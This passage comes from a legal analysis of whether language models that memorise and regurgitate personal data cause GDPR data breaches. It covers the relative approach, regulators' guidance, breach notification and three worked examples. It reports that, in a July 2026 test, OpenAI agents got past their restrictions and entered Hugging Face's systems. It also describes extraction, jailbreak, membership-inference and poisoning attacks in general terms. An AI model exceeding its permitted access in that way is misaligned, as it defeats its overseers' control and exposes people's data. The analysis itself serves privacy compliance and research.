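The law firm VISCHER argues that the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another. It takes the "relative" approach, under which information is personal data only for those who can reasonably identify the person concerned. The firm compares a model to a locked vault of personal data, with the prompt as the key. On this view, people who have the model but no prompt that would retrieve the data hold no personal data, although they must still keep the model away from anyone who might have such a prompt.

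On this view, a company that uses a model only to summarise its own documents can treat the model as free of personal data, because it has no reason to type prompts that would bring out a stranger's details. The operator of a public chatbot has to expect questions about public figures, so its model does contain data about them. VISCHER suggests that the operator could deny holding data about other people until someone asks about them.

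This view avoids the odd result that anyone who downloads a model becomes a controller responsible for everyone whose data it contains. But it fits security law badly, because the woman in example B would gain protection only after somebody had asked the chatbot about her, and a company needs safeguards in place before that happens.

The law firm VISCHER also proposes varying the wording of the question and the randomness of the output to tell stored data from guesses. When it asked GPT-4o for the birthday of the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the model gave different days in October 1987. VISCHER concluded that the model had stored the month and year but was guessing the day. When the question used his full first name, Maximilian, the model gave one day with a fairly high probability, so it had probably stored the day too.

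The test is useful for facts that a model repeats consistently, but a memorised phone number that appears only after many attempts would look like a guess.

The EU Court of Justice gave the relative approach some support in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers and kept the information that linked the codes to names. The Court held that such pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify anybody. But it held that the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them, which it could.

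VISCHER also describes memorised data as pseudonymised, with the prompt as the missing information. The comparison with Deloitte's position is imperfect, because the Single Resolution Board could withhold its list of names, but anyone with access to a model can try prompts, some of which need only contain a person's name.

Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) consulted on the question in the summer of 2025. The commissioner's announcement stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). Respondents' views varied widely. eco, an association of internet companies, argued that outputs usually contain no personal information, so using a trained model is comparable to using anonymised data. The civil society group D64 (2025) argued that because providers cannot prove that people are unidentifiable, the law should treat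 their models as processing personal data.

Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, presented the results for the commissioner's office in January. More than half of the 30 submissions came from business. A sixth of respondents said language models are never anonymous, a sixth said they always are, and the remaining two thirds wanted a decision based on the risk in each case. Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction, which 37% called real or high and 27% called low. These figures cover only those who chose to respond, and the commissioner did not present them as a ruling.

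### The attempt to change the definition

The European Commission tried to write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have amended Article 4(1) so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else can. The information would not have become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A company storing a model could have argued that, from its own position, the weights contained no personal data, whatever a thief might extract from them.

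The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that several government delegations thought the change too substantial.

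On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position, which keeps the current definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council also wants new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. In one draft, the Council proposed moving part of the "reasonably likely" test from the recitals into a new Article 29a and having the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation.

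Negotiations with the European Parliament could still change this. If the definition is kept, authorities would still have to follow the Court's judgments when interpreting it, so the relative approach would not be rejected altogether. France supported the Council's change of position on that basis, and its comments in Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) welcome the present definition as the Court has most recently interpreted it.

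### What the dispute changes for breach law

Whether the weights contain personal data matters little when a chatbot shows a user a real person's phone number. HmbBfDI accepts that outputs can be personal data and that people can ask to have them corrected or deleted. In a footnote to its paper, it doubts whether records obtained through an extraction attack would count as personal data, but a phone number next to its owner's name clearly relates to an identifiable person. VISCHER goes further and holds that an output can be personal data even if the model invented it. A provider therefore cannot dismiss a complaint about an output just by arguing that its model stores no personal data.

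The answer matters much more if someone steals the weights. Suppose a thief copies the hospital's model in example C but has not yet used it. On Hamburg's reasoning, the thief has a file without personal data, so the hospital has had a security incident but not a personal data breach. Patient data would appear only if the thief got the model to produce it, and the hospital could not see that happen.

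Under the EDPB's test, the hospital should have considered this possibility beforehand, because the assessment covers unintended third parties and unintended disclosure of the model. It may have relied on restricting the model to its staff, but the theft removes that protection. The thief can run the model without filters, query it as often as they like, and read the probability of each token directly. If patients' notes are recoverable under those conditions, the theft has given the thief access to personal data, even before they prompt the model.

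The relative approach probably leads to the same conclusion here. VISCHER compares an unused model to an encrypted file without its key, but someone who steals a hospital's model may well be looking for patient data. The firm also accepts that an organisation discloses personal data if the recipient can identify the people concerned, even when the organisation cannot.

Under the EDPB's breach guidelines, a controller may not have to report the theft of properly encrypted data if the key is safe. Comparing a model to encrypted data could mislead a hospital that is deciding whether to report a stolen model, because the thief can prompt the model without a key. If a model was fine-tuned on confidential records, it is prudent to assume that its weights contain personal data unless testing shows otherwise.

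Nolte and colleagues consider it likely to be a data breach if a controller passes on a model without a legal basis and someone then inverts it, which means reconstructing training data from it. They also take the broader view that copying or sharing such a model is itself processing of personal data. This suggests that passing on the model may be a breach even if nobody inverts it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights intends other people to have them, so the release is harder to call a security failure. If the weights contain personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for publishing them. Nolte and colleagues apply this requirement to researchers who upload models to sites such as Hugging Face. A release without a legal basis would be unlawful, but unlawful processing is not automatically a breach of security. The release would still be hard to undo, because the developer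 cannot recall downloaded copies.

The views also differ when a company's engineers discover a weakness that nobody seems to have exploited, such as a prompt that makes its chatbot recite private phone numbers. If the weights contain personal data, the company is like one that has left a customer database open to the internet. It has to fix the weakness and search its logs for signs that an outsider exploited it. The weakness alone is not a personal data breach, because Article 4(12) requires a result such as disclosure or access, but the company may already have failed in its duty to keep the data secure.

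In the view of Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), the weights held no personal data for the company to secure, and only an output could expose any. HmbBfDI still tells organisations that run a model to use the developer's safeguards and add their own, such as filters, to prevent extraction. A company that follows this advice would therefore fix the weakness too, but it would have a better argument that it had broken no security duty before the first disclosure.

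That argument would not settle whether the disclosure itself was a breach. Article 4(12) covers personal data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed", so it can apply to a phone number that the system generates and sends to a user, even if the number was never stored in the weights.

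## Does a memorised output meet the legal definition of a breach?

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, an unauthorised disclosure is a personal data breach only if a "breach of security" led to it. If a chatbot gives a user a stranger's phone number, it is fairly easy to argue that the disclosure was unauthorised. A breach of security is harder to establish, because the chatbot may have worked as designed.

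### Is the output an unauthorised disclosure?

The definition covers data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed", so it can apply to a phone number in an output regardless of what the weights contain. The provider has usually already processed the number when it collected a web page containing it and trained the model on that page.

A disclosure can be a breach even if nobody intended it. Article 4(12) refers to "accidental or unlawful" events. Those words come before "destruction, loss, alteration" rather than directly before "disclosure", but the EDPB defines a breach of confidentiality as an "unauthorised or accidental" disclosure or access. It also makes little difference whether the chatbot gave the number without being asked for it, which is a disclosure, or a user extracted it, which is access. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of privacy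 harm in AI systems, treats extraction as disclosing data or making them available, both of which count as processing under the GDPR.

The EDPB explains "unauthorised" in terms of recipients who are not authorised to receive the data, but it does not say who does the authorising. A sensible reading is to ask first whom the controller meant to receive the data, and then whether the law allowed the controller to include them. A hospital can authorise a ward nurse to read a patient's notes, but not everyone who uses its letter-writing software. If the controller's permission were always enough, a company could avoid every breach by announcing that its chatbot may tell anyone anything. But the word would mean the same as "unlawful" if it covered every disclosure without a legal basis.

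### Is there a breach of security?

A provider could reasonably argue that regurgitation involves no breach of security. Nobody stole a password or exploited a software fault. The user was entitled to ask a question, and the model answered as it always does, by choosing probable tokens. Training had rewarded it for giving the right digits a high probability. The provider may have broken other rules, for instance by training on the number without a legal basis, but the GDPR has other remedies for that, such as erasure and fines.

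The EDPB's documents give this argument some support. Its breach guidelines state that every personal data breach is a security incident, so an unlawful disclosure does not by itself amount to a breach. Opinion 28/2024 lists output filters against regurgitation among its "mitigating measures", which can help a company show that its interest in using personal data is not overridden by the interests of the people concerned. If a filter is optional, a provider without one has not necessarily failed to keep the data secure. However, the EDPB adds that the GDPR may require some of these measures, depending on the circumstances.

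Many ordinary breaches happen while software is working as built, so the fact that a model worked as built does not settle whether a memorised output is a breach. For example, when an employee emails a patient list to the wrong address, the mail server is working correctly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives a closer comparison in a guide to managing AI risks for the EU's own institutions. Many companies use a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The EDPS (2025) warns that an API with badly defined access controls may expose more data than its operator intended, and lists this as a way data breaches can happen. An API that exposes data for this reason is also working as configured.

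According to a footnote in the EDPB's breach guidelines, security incidents are not limited to outside attacks and include "incidents from internal processing that breach security principles". This makes it harder to argue that a breach requires an intruder. The main security principle is in Article 5(1)(f), which requires appropriate protection against unauthorised or unlawful processing and accidental loss. Article 32 adds that security measures must suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost.

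Researchers have been publishing extraction attacks on language models for years, and providers have several ways to reduce leakage. In its October 2025 orientations on generative AI, the EDPS (2025) tells EU institutions to add controls for known vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and model inversion. If a provider releases a chatbot without such controls and the chatbot gives out private phone numbers, the provider can hardly use the lack of safeguards to argue that its security did not fail.

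Permission to use a chatbot also does not authorise a person to receive everything it can output. Similarly, a bank has had a breach if one customer sees another's balance, even though both are allowed to log in to its website.

This reasoning needs a limit, or every violation of the GDPR would become a data breach. The EDPB writes in its guidelines that a breach is a type of security incident. In the preceding paragraph, it seems to go further, writing that unauthorised or unlawful processing may include "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Taken literally, that would include a company's failure to publish a privacy notice. But the phrase "unauthorised or unlawful processing" comes from Article 5(1)(f) and does not appear in Article 4(12).

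If a shop sells its customer list to an advertiser without a legal basis, the sale is unlawful, but the shop's security has not failed, because the list went where the shop sent it. This suggests a workable reading of "breach of security" as personal data reaching someone whose access the controller's safeguards were meant to prevent, or should have prevented. If the controller intended the disclosure, the question is whether it was lawful. When a chatbot regurgitates private contact details, it usually looks more like a security problem, because providers do not want their chatbots to do this.

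Article 4(12) also requires the breach of security to lead to the disclosure, so anyone arguing that a breach occurred needs to identify a failure besides the output itself. They usually can, because the provider let the model memorise the personal data and had no effective safeguard to stop the model from disclosing it in response to a user's prompt.

### What have data protection authorities said?

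The clearest official statement is in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a how-to sheet for providers from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The sheet explains how to test whether a model is anonymous. Its last section covers providers that wrongly decided the GDPR did not apply, either because they overlooked a vulnerability or extraction techniques later improved.

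The CNIL says that after an extraction, the provider should prevent anyone from exploiting the vulnerability and, where possible, consider whether someone already has and who it was. The provider must decide whether the incident counts as a breach under Article 33. If it does, the provider must document the breach, including the nature of the data, how the data spread and the consequences. The provider must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and must also inform those people if the risk is high. Depending on how serious the incident is, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain the model or remove it.

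This wording rules out a general exemption for AI models, but not every extraction is a breach, so the provider still has to apply the definition to the facts. The passage refers only to "extraction", whereas the sheet's introduction distinguishes regurgitation during normal use from the results of an attack. It is therefore less certain whether an accidental disclosure to an ordinary user is a breach. However, the CNIL recommends giving users a way to report incidents, such as a button in the interface, which suggests it expects reports of some problems that did not begin with an attack.

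Opinion 28/2024 does not say whether a memorised output is a breach. The Irish authority had asked about anonymity, legitimate interests and the effects of unlawful training, not about breach notification. But the EDPB mentions identity theft and fraud among the dangers when someone can work out what personal data a model was trained on, whether by accident or through an attack. It also suggests letting people report regurgitation and how to reproduce it, so that the controller can check the claim.

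The EDPS comes closer to an answer in its guide to AI risks, where the section on security covers the disclosure of training data through a model's outputs. The EDPS lists regurgitation, membership inference and model inversion as ways this can happen. The guide is relevant beyond EU institutions because their data protection regulation defines a breach in the same words as the GDPR. But the part about outputs does not use the term "data breach", which appears in the next two parts, on compromised training data and insecure interfaces. A reader can infer that regurgitation may be a breach, since the guide treats it as a security problem, but the EDPS does not say so there.

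Hamburg's data protection authority would probably reach a different result, at least for records obtained through an extraction attack. It doubts whether such records are personal data, and a personal data breach must involve personal data.

*Algorithms that Remember* (2018), by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards, considered a company that passes on a model without a legal basis, after which somebody inverts it. They concluded that this would probably be both a data breach and a violation of the security principle. They called this "relatively shocking", because one attraction of trading models is that companies don't have to keep sending each other large datasets. Nolte and colleagues base their similar view on this analysis. The scenario involves an unlawful transfer as well as an attack, so it only indirectly supports treating a provider's own chatbot in the same way.

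### Does a breach prove that the provider was at fault?

A breach does not by itself prove poor security, though a provider may be reluctant to use the word because it sounds like an admission of it. The EU Court of Justice drew this distinction in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (case C-340/21), decided in December 2023. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's national revenue agency, and personal data on more than six million people had appeared online. One of those people sued the agency, fearing that somebody would misuse the data.

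The Court held that unauthorised disclosure or access does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to take measures appropriate to the risk, not to prevent every breach, so a national court has to examine the measures. In a claim for compensation, however, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. It also cannot escape liability merely because an outsider carried out the attack.

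The case arose from a hack, so the Court did not have to decide whether a breach of security requires an intruder. Its reasoning still helps to interpret Article 4(12). If "breach of security" meant "inadequate security measures", every personal data breach would prove that the measures were inadequate, an inference the Court rejected. It makes more sense to read the phrase as describing what happened to the data, and to judge the controller's conduct separately. On this reading, a provider cannot avoid notification by showing that it had good filters that failed.

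The CNIL makes the same distinction for AI models. In its view, an extraction can count as a breach even if the provider did nothing wrong. A provider may escape liability, for instance, if it concluded from a sufficient and well-documented analysis that its model was anonymous, an unforeseeable technical advance then made extraction possible, and the provider responded properly.

Providers will be able to use that excuse less often as the attacks become better known. The French sheet says they should look for warning signs such as duplicated data, rare records and fine-tuning on personal data, and should test most models trained on personal data by attacking them. A provider that did none of this would struggle to argue that a well-known type of attack was unforeseeable.

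Providers may not be able to rely even on official advice. The EDPS includes MEMFREE decoding among its suggested safeguards, but this filter blocks only exact copies of training data, not close ones. A provider that used it could point to the EDPS's recommendation, but Ippolito and colleagues explain the filter's weakness in the same paper that the EDPS cites for it.

### Attackers, ordinary users and researchers

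A chatbot might give the same memorised text to a criminal collecting phone numbers, a person asking an innocent question and a researcher testing the chatbot. KC and colleagues argue that the legal consequences can differ depending on the person's role and intent, how predictable the disclosure was and its legal basis. Under Article 4(12), however, the disclosure or access must be unauthorised and result from a breach of security. The article does not mention the recipient's motive.

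An attacker who uses a jailbreak to obtain phone numbers has defeated a safeguard, so this case easily meets both parts of the definition. It may also be the case where the provider is least to blame, particularly if the jailbreak was new.

A user who receives a number by accident has not bypassed any safeguard. An authority could call this a breach only if it accepted that a missing or ineffective safeguard is enough. The footnote on internal processing supports that view, as does the comparison with a misaddressed email, because the person who receives one is usually just as innocent. The recipient's good faith matters more to the provider's risk assessment than to whether there was a breach, since a person with no interest in the number is less likely to misuse it.

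Researchers who extract personal data from a model may or may not be authorised to see it. If a provider hires a team to attack its model, the team is allowed to see the output, within the terms of the contract. The CNIL expects providers to carry out such tests, and treating every successful test as a breach would discourage them. But a provider can only authorise access to data it is entitled to share. A hospital's software engineer may have permission to test a model but no right to read patients' notes, so the hospital should plan for what the test might reveal.

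Independent researchers usually have no such permission. When Nasr's team extracted thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT, its members had the same access as ordinary customers. On a strict reading, any personal data they obtained went to unauthorised recipients. Researchers who handle the data carefully pose little danger to the people concerned, but their success shows that somebody else could have done the same. The provider then needs to search its logs, if it kept any, for earlier uses of the technique.

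Sometimes an AI agent obtains personal data that no human asked for. KC and colleagues discuss an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions during an internal security test, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained a small amount of private information. That information came from live systems rather than a model's weights, but an agent could also obtain a memorised phone number and post it publicly. KC and colleagues argue that when there is no human motive to examine, responsibility should depend on who decided the purposes and means of the activity and what they could have foreseen.

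### Can membership inference be a breach?

Membership inference reveals only that a record was in the training data. In *Algorithms that Remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards argue that this fact is itself personal data, even if it seems trivial. They rely on *Nowak* (2017), in which the EU Court of Justice held that personal data can include any kind of information that relates to a person by its content, purpose or effect. KC and colleagues note that if the training data came from a hospital, a record's presence also shows that the person was a patient.

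Article 4(12) does not require an attacker to obtain a word-for-word copy of a record, so successful membership inference could be unauthorised access to personal data. It is hard to decide when the inference has succeeded, because the attacker gets a probability rather than a document.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague took part in a study of a rare disease. A weak attack gives a positive result for 60% of participants and 40% of everyone else. If the colleague's record tests positive, the probability rises only to about 1.5%:

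(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.40) ≈ 0.015.

If the attack instead gives a positive result for 99% of participants and 0.1% of everyone else, the probability rises to about 91%. This attacker has very probably learned the colleague's diagnosis, unlike the first, who has learned almost nothing.

Treating only the second result as a disclosure would be reasonable, although the GDPR sets no threshold. Attacks on models trained on web text resemble the weak one. But a hospital cannot rely on an attack performing poorly on average, because some patients may be much more exposed than others.

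Some harmful inferences fall outside the definition. KC and colleagues describe a cancer survivor who may, under national law, withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor discusses the illness with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, then later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft does not mention cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

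This example shows the limits of Article 4(12), although the information comes from the chatbot's memory feature, not its training data. The survivor loses a legal protection even though each step appears lawful. KC's team call this "compositional" harm, because it arises from the combination of steps and someone reviewing any one step would not see it. But the survivor submitted the questionnaire personally, so nobody gained unauthorised access to anything. If "disclosure" covered such cases, a provider could rarely tell when a breach had happened.

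### False and partly false outputs

Chatbots also make up personal details. If an output is entirely invented, it does not breach the confidentiality of any training record. The EDPS treats invented facts about people as a problem of accuracy, which is a separate principle in data protection law.

The EDPS orientations on generative AI describe how an institution might respond when an individual complains that an internal chatbot gives false information about their employment history. The institution cannot find the source of the error in its own data and at first says it cannot correct the error. The individual then sends the full conversation, including the prompts, and the institution adds an instruction that stops the chatbot from repeating the false statement. The EDPS treats the case as a request for rectification and does not mention breach notification.

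A partly false output may still contain personal data from the training data. The EDPB accepts that people may extract "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model. If a chatbot gives a woman's real phone number but the wrong street, strangers can still ring her. If it attaches her number to another person's name, she may get calls meant for that person, who has a separate complaint about accuracy. The provider should therefore check each detail rather than dismiss the whole answer because one part is wrong.

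If a chatbot guesses a real phone number, it is harder to call this a breach of security, because the provider never held the number and so did not fail to protect it. The provider can search its training data for the number. Finding it there makes memorisation a plausible explanation but does not rule out a lucky guess.

Article 4(12) also lists the "alteration" of personal data, which the EDPB treats as a breach of integrity, meaning an unauthorised or accidental change to the data. An invented answer is unlikely to count, because it normally leaves the underlying records unchanged. Data poisoning is an exception, because an attacker tampers with the training data to make the finished model give wrong answers. The EDPS says that compromising the data in this way can lead to a data breach.

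### Applying the definition to the three examples

In example A, the chatbot tells a user where a public official was born. This discloses personal data, but it is not a breach, because no safeguard failed or was missing. The provider wants its chatbot to answer such questions, the user is one of the people it means to serve, and the official's own biography gives the birthplace. If the provider had no legal basis for training on the official's data, it has broken the law in another way, as did the shop that sold its customer list.

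In example C, a member of the hospital's staff types a few ordinary words and receives the notes of a patient they are not treating. They had no right to see the notes, and the hospital's records system would normally have denied them access. The hospital bypassed its own access controls when it trained a model on the notes and gave it to staff. This is very likely a breach, even though the user did nothing wrong and the software worked as designed. If the patient's own doctor had received the same text, there would have been no unauthorised disclosure.

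The CNIL uses a similar hospital to explain how much testing a provider should do. The hospital takes a model trained on public data and fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' identities with codes. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public training data. The CNIL says the hospital can either assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract and protect the model accordingly, or carry out harder attacks to test whether they are. A hospital that did neither would struggle to show later that its security had been appropriate. Replacing names with codes would not necessarily prevent a breach, because a colleague might recognise a patient from a rare diagnosis and a date.

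Example B is the hardest. The chatbot gives out a private person's phone number, which it learned from a forgotten page on a club's website. The page was public, and a search engine operator would not normally report a breach for leading a user to it. The provider could argue that a number anyone can look up is not confidential, so repeating it does not breach confidentiality.

The GDPR still protects personal data that are public, and Article 4(12) makes no exception for them. The provider probably never meant its chatbot to give out private contact details. If it had trained the model to refuse such requests and the model answered anyway, there is good reason to call the result a breach of security. If it had no safeguard, the answer depends on whether the risk was serious enough for Article 32 to require one, as it probably was for a public chatbot trained on unfiltered web pages.

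An authority could still decide that such a disclosure is unlawful without being a security failure, and the CNIL's wording allows that. The woman's position is stronger if the club deleted the page after the provider copied it. The chatbot may then be the only place where a stranger can find her number, and the provider can no longer argue that anyone could have looked it up.

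## When must a breach be notified, and by whom?

If a memorised output is a personal data breach, the authority must be notified unless a risk to people is unlikely, and the people affected must be told if a high risk is likely. A provider whose chatbot has given out a phone number therefore has to judge how much harm could follow. It also needs to know when the 72-hour period for notifying the authority began, and whether the duty to notify falls on it or on a business that uses its model.

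### How serious the risk must be

The EDPB tells controllers to consider how severe and how likely the possible harm is, but gives no formula for combining the two. Relevant facts include how sensitive the data are, how easily the recipient could identify the person, how many people the breach affects and how long the effects could last. A controller that is unsure should notify.

Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm now that the disclosure has happened. If a chatbot had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain phone number, that does not reduce the risk of harm once a user has the number. The provider can still use that probability to estimate how often other users have received it.

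If a breach reveals health data, political opinions, religious beliefs or criminal convictions, controllers should assume that damage is likely. Revealing a name and address is usually less dangerous, but the EDPB gives the example of a birth parent who learns the name and address of their child's adoptive parent, which could have very severe consequences for both the adoptive parent and the child. A chatbot provider rarely knows enough about the person whose data its model repeated to rule out similar harm.

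The risk also depends on who received the data. A company that sends a file to the wrong department, or to a regular supplier, may be able to trust the recipient to delete it, and this can remove the risk. A provider could have the same confidence in a security tester it has hired, but it usually knows far less about the people who use its public chatbot.

### Personal data that are already public

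Much of the personal data that models memorise comes from public web pages. The EDPB accepts that a controller may not have to notify a breach if the data were already public and disclosing them is unlikely to put the person at risk. If a model repeats a phone number that is already on a public website, the provider still has to assess whether the disclosure is likely to put the person at risk.

Public facts can become more dangerous when combined. Suppose one site names a woman's employer, another gives the time and place of her weekly running club, and a third shows her front door. Few strangers would find all three, but a chatbot that had memorised them could put them in one answer. The EDPB warns that a combination of personal data is typically more sensitive than a single item, and tells controllers to consider what else is available about the person. It also points out that harmless-looking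 data can be useful to criminals. For instance, a list of customers who have paused their deliveries while on holiday shows whose homes are empty.

One way to apply this is to compare what a stranger could realistically have found before with what the chatbot supplied. If the phone number is the first result in a search for the woman's name, the chatbot has added little. It has added much more if the number was on the fortieth page of an old document, or on a page its owner has since deleted.

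### Grading the three examples

Example A, the public official's birthplace, would not need to be reported even if an authority treated it as a breach. Anyone can find the town in an encyclopaedia, so one more mention of it creates no new risk.

In example B, the provider should probably notify the authority. Article 33 requires notification unless a risk is unlikely, even if disclosing a private person's phone number seldom causes serious harm. The recipient is a stranger who asked for this woman's contact details and so probably meant to use them, and almost nobody visited the page containing her number. The provider would not usually have to tell the woman, because unwanted calls are a risk but not normally a high one. That would change if, for example, she had moved to get away from a violent former partner.

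Example C is the most serious because the model discloses a patient's diagnosis. If someone outside the hospital reads it, the hospital should notify the authority and tell the patient. The case is less clear if one employee sees the note, reports it and deletes it. The comparison with a file sent to the wrong department suggests that the hospital need not notify anyone, but the presumption of damage for health data suggests the opposite. The EDPB leaves such cases to individual assessment. Before relying on the employee's discretion, the hospital would also have to check that its model had not shown patients' notes to anyone else.

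### When the 72 hours begin

The notification period starts once the controller has the "reasonable degree of certainty" that the EDPB requires. The controller does not yet need to know how many people are involved or what caused the incident.

After a first warning, the controller may carry out a short investigation, during which it does not yet count as aware. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank customer rings to say she has received somebody else's statement. The bank confirms the breach within 24 hours and looks for a fault that could have affected other customers. If she rang at nine on Monday morning and the bank finished at nine on Tuesday, it would have until nine on Friday to notify the authority.

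A controller cannot postpone the deadline by ignoring the warning. It should begin investigating as soon as possible and finish within a short period, except in exceptional cases. If it is slow to act and a breach did occur, an authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

A provider could learn about a memorised output in several ways:

- **A user's complaint.** Suppose a woman sends the provider a screenshot of a chatbot giving a stranger her number. She can confirm that the number is real, and the provider can check its logs to see whether the chatbot took it from a web search. This is close to another of the EDPB's examples, in which somebody who has received a customer's data by mistake sends the controller proof. The controller is then aware without any doubt. A message that merely alleges that "your model leaks data" would justify an investigation but would not start the clock.

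- **A published paper.** A paper that reports real personal data from a named chatbot is strong evidence that its authors, at least, obtained those data. Researchers often black out the details, but the provider can repeat the attack and compare the results with its training data. A paper about another company's model proves nothing about the provider's own. It is still a reason to run tests, because the CNIL recommends that providers regularly check their analysis of a model against the latest research.

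- **The provider's own tests.** A hired team that is authorised to see what it extracts does not start the clock by succeeding. The provider should then search its logs for users who did the same thing. If it finds one, it becomes aware of a breach at that point.

- **Logs.** A conversation containing a disclosure may sit in a provider's logs for months before anyone reads it. The provider is probably not aware of the breach during that time, but the EDPB regards the ability to detect breaches promptly as part of a controller's security duties, and suggests software that analyses logs and raises alerts. A provider that never looked could therefore avoid the notification deadline and still be in breach of Article 32.

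Keeping more logs reduces users' privacy, because chatbot conversations contain their own personal data. A provider could limit this by scanning outputs for contact details as the chatbot generates them and storing only the outputs that the scan flags. The scan would miss memorised data with no recognisable format, such as a diagnosis.

### The extraction of training data from ChatGPT

The attack on ChatGPT by Milad Nasr and colleagues shows how much the timetables of security research and data protection law differ. The team discovered the weakness on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published their paper on 28 November. They had given OpenAI 90 days to deal with the problem, a standard period in security research but 30 times the GDPR's 72-hour limit for notifying a breach.

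The seven weeks before 30 August do not count towards the deadline, because the researchers did not work for OpenAI and their knowledge was not OpenAI's. If their report that day included real people's contact details, it gave OpenAI conclusive proof of a disclosure. If that disclosure was a notifiable breach, the 72 hours would have ended on 2 September. OpenAI might have needed to verify the findings first, but it had the training data, which the researchers lacked, so it was well placed to do this within days.

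A provider can notify an authority within 72 hours while researchers keep the details of the weakness secret, because the notification does not make them public. Telling the people affected is riskier, since an announcement may encourage others to try the attack. Recital 86 of the GDPR allows the controller more time to tell them if it first needs to stop similar breaches.

There is no public record that OpenAI notified a data protection authority about this extraction, or that any authority decided it should have. OpenAI may still have done so, because authorities do not normally publish the notifications they receive. If it did not, it may have concluded that there was no breach, or that careful researchers posed no risk to anyone. The second conclusion would have covered only the researchers' own access, so OpenAI would still have needed to find out whether others had used the technique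 during the months when it worked.

OpenAI would also have had to notify more than one authority. A company with its main establishment in the EU reports a cross-border breach to a single lead authority, but OpenAI could not do this for ChatGPT until February 2024. The EDPB says that a company without an EU establishment must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. A company that does not know whose data its model has disclosed can only guess which countries those are.

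### Known weaknesses without known victims

A provider may know that its model can disclose personal data but have no evidence that anyone outside the company has obtained them. The EDPB considers a similar case, in which an error in a website hosting company's code lets any user open any other user's account. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the error, a notifiable breach may not have occurred. The hosting company's customers would probably still have to record the error, or it might be a security failure under Article 32.

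By this reasoning, a test that extracts personal data from a chatbot does not by itself start the notification period. But a lack of evidence that users received the data means little if the provider has deleted its logs, or if the weakness can appear in ordinary conversations. Suppose tests show a private phone number in one of every 100,000 answers to a common type of question, and users have asked such questions five million times. The expected number of disclosures is 5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 50. If the test questions resemble the real ones, the provider can be reasonably certain that at least one disclosure has happened, even though it cannot identify any recipient.

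The assessment can also change after an incident. The EDPB explains that losing an encrypted device may not require notification at first, but may require it later if someone discovers a flaw in the encryption. The same should apply to a stolen model. A hospital might reasonably decide not to report the theft because thorough tests had recovered no patient data from the model. If researchers then published a much better extraction method, possibly years later, the hospital would have to reassess the risk.

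### Who has to notify

For a public chatbot, the company that trained the model and runs the service is normally the controller that has to notify. In example C, the hospital is the controller of its patients' notes, and a cloud company that trains the model under the hospital's instructions is a processor.

Who should notify is harder to determine when a business builds a product on another company's model. For example, a travel company might run a customer-service chatbot through a provider's API, and the chatbot might tell a customer a stranger's phone number. The number came from the provider's training data, which the travel company did not choose and cannot inspect. The provider is usually the travel company's processor for customers' messages, but it never held the stranger's number on the travel company's behalf.

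One view is that the travel company must notify because it is the controller of everything its chatbot tells customers. Another is that the provider is responsible for the number because it decided to train on it. The CNIL does not choose between these views, but says that everyone in the chain who uses a model subject to the GDPR has obligations under it, although compliance depends heavily on the provider. It has promised further guidance. Until that guidance appears, each company should assess the breach for itself, and the contract between them should settle who contacts the authority. The EDPB recommends such an arrangement for joint controllers (organisations that decide together why and how to process data).

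If the provider acts as a processor, it only has to inform each affected customer, and in principle the customer becomes aware at that point. A single fault in a popular model could therefore lead thousands of businesses to notify authorities about the same problem. The provider can notify on their behalf if the contracts allow it, but each business remains legally responsible.

Article 33 requires a processor to tell its controller about a breach, but it does not require the travel company to tell a provider that is a separate controller. The travel company or its customers will normally see the output first, but the provider may be the only one able to explain it. A contract clause requiring the travel company to pass on reports of such output would solve this problem.

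The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, does not see the outputs. A company that downloads the model and offers it to clients is a controller for that use and would have to report disclosures by its own service. It usually doesn't have the training data to search, but it can use the weights to calculate how likely the model is to output a given phone number. The GDPR does not apply to a person who runs the model for purely private purposes.

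The developer of an open-weight model learns of disclosures only from its own tests or other people's reports. It can then publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

### Estimating how many people are affected

A company can count the rows in a stolen customer database to give the authority a rough number of people affected, but a provider whose chatbot has disclosed one phone number may have no idea how many others the model has memorised.

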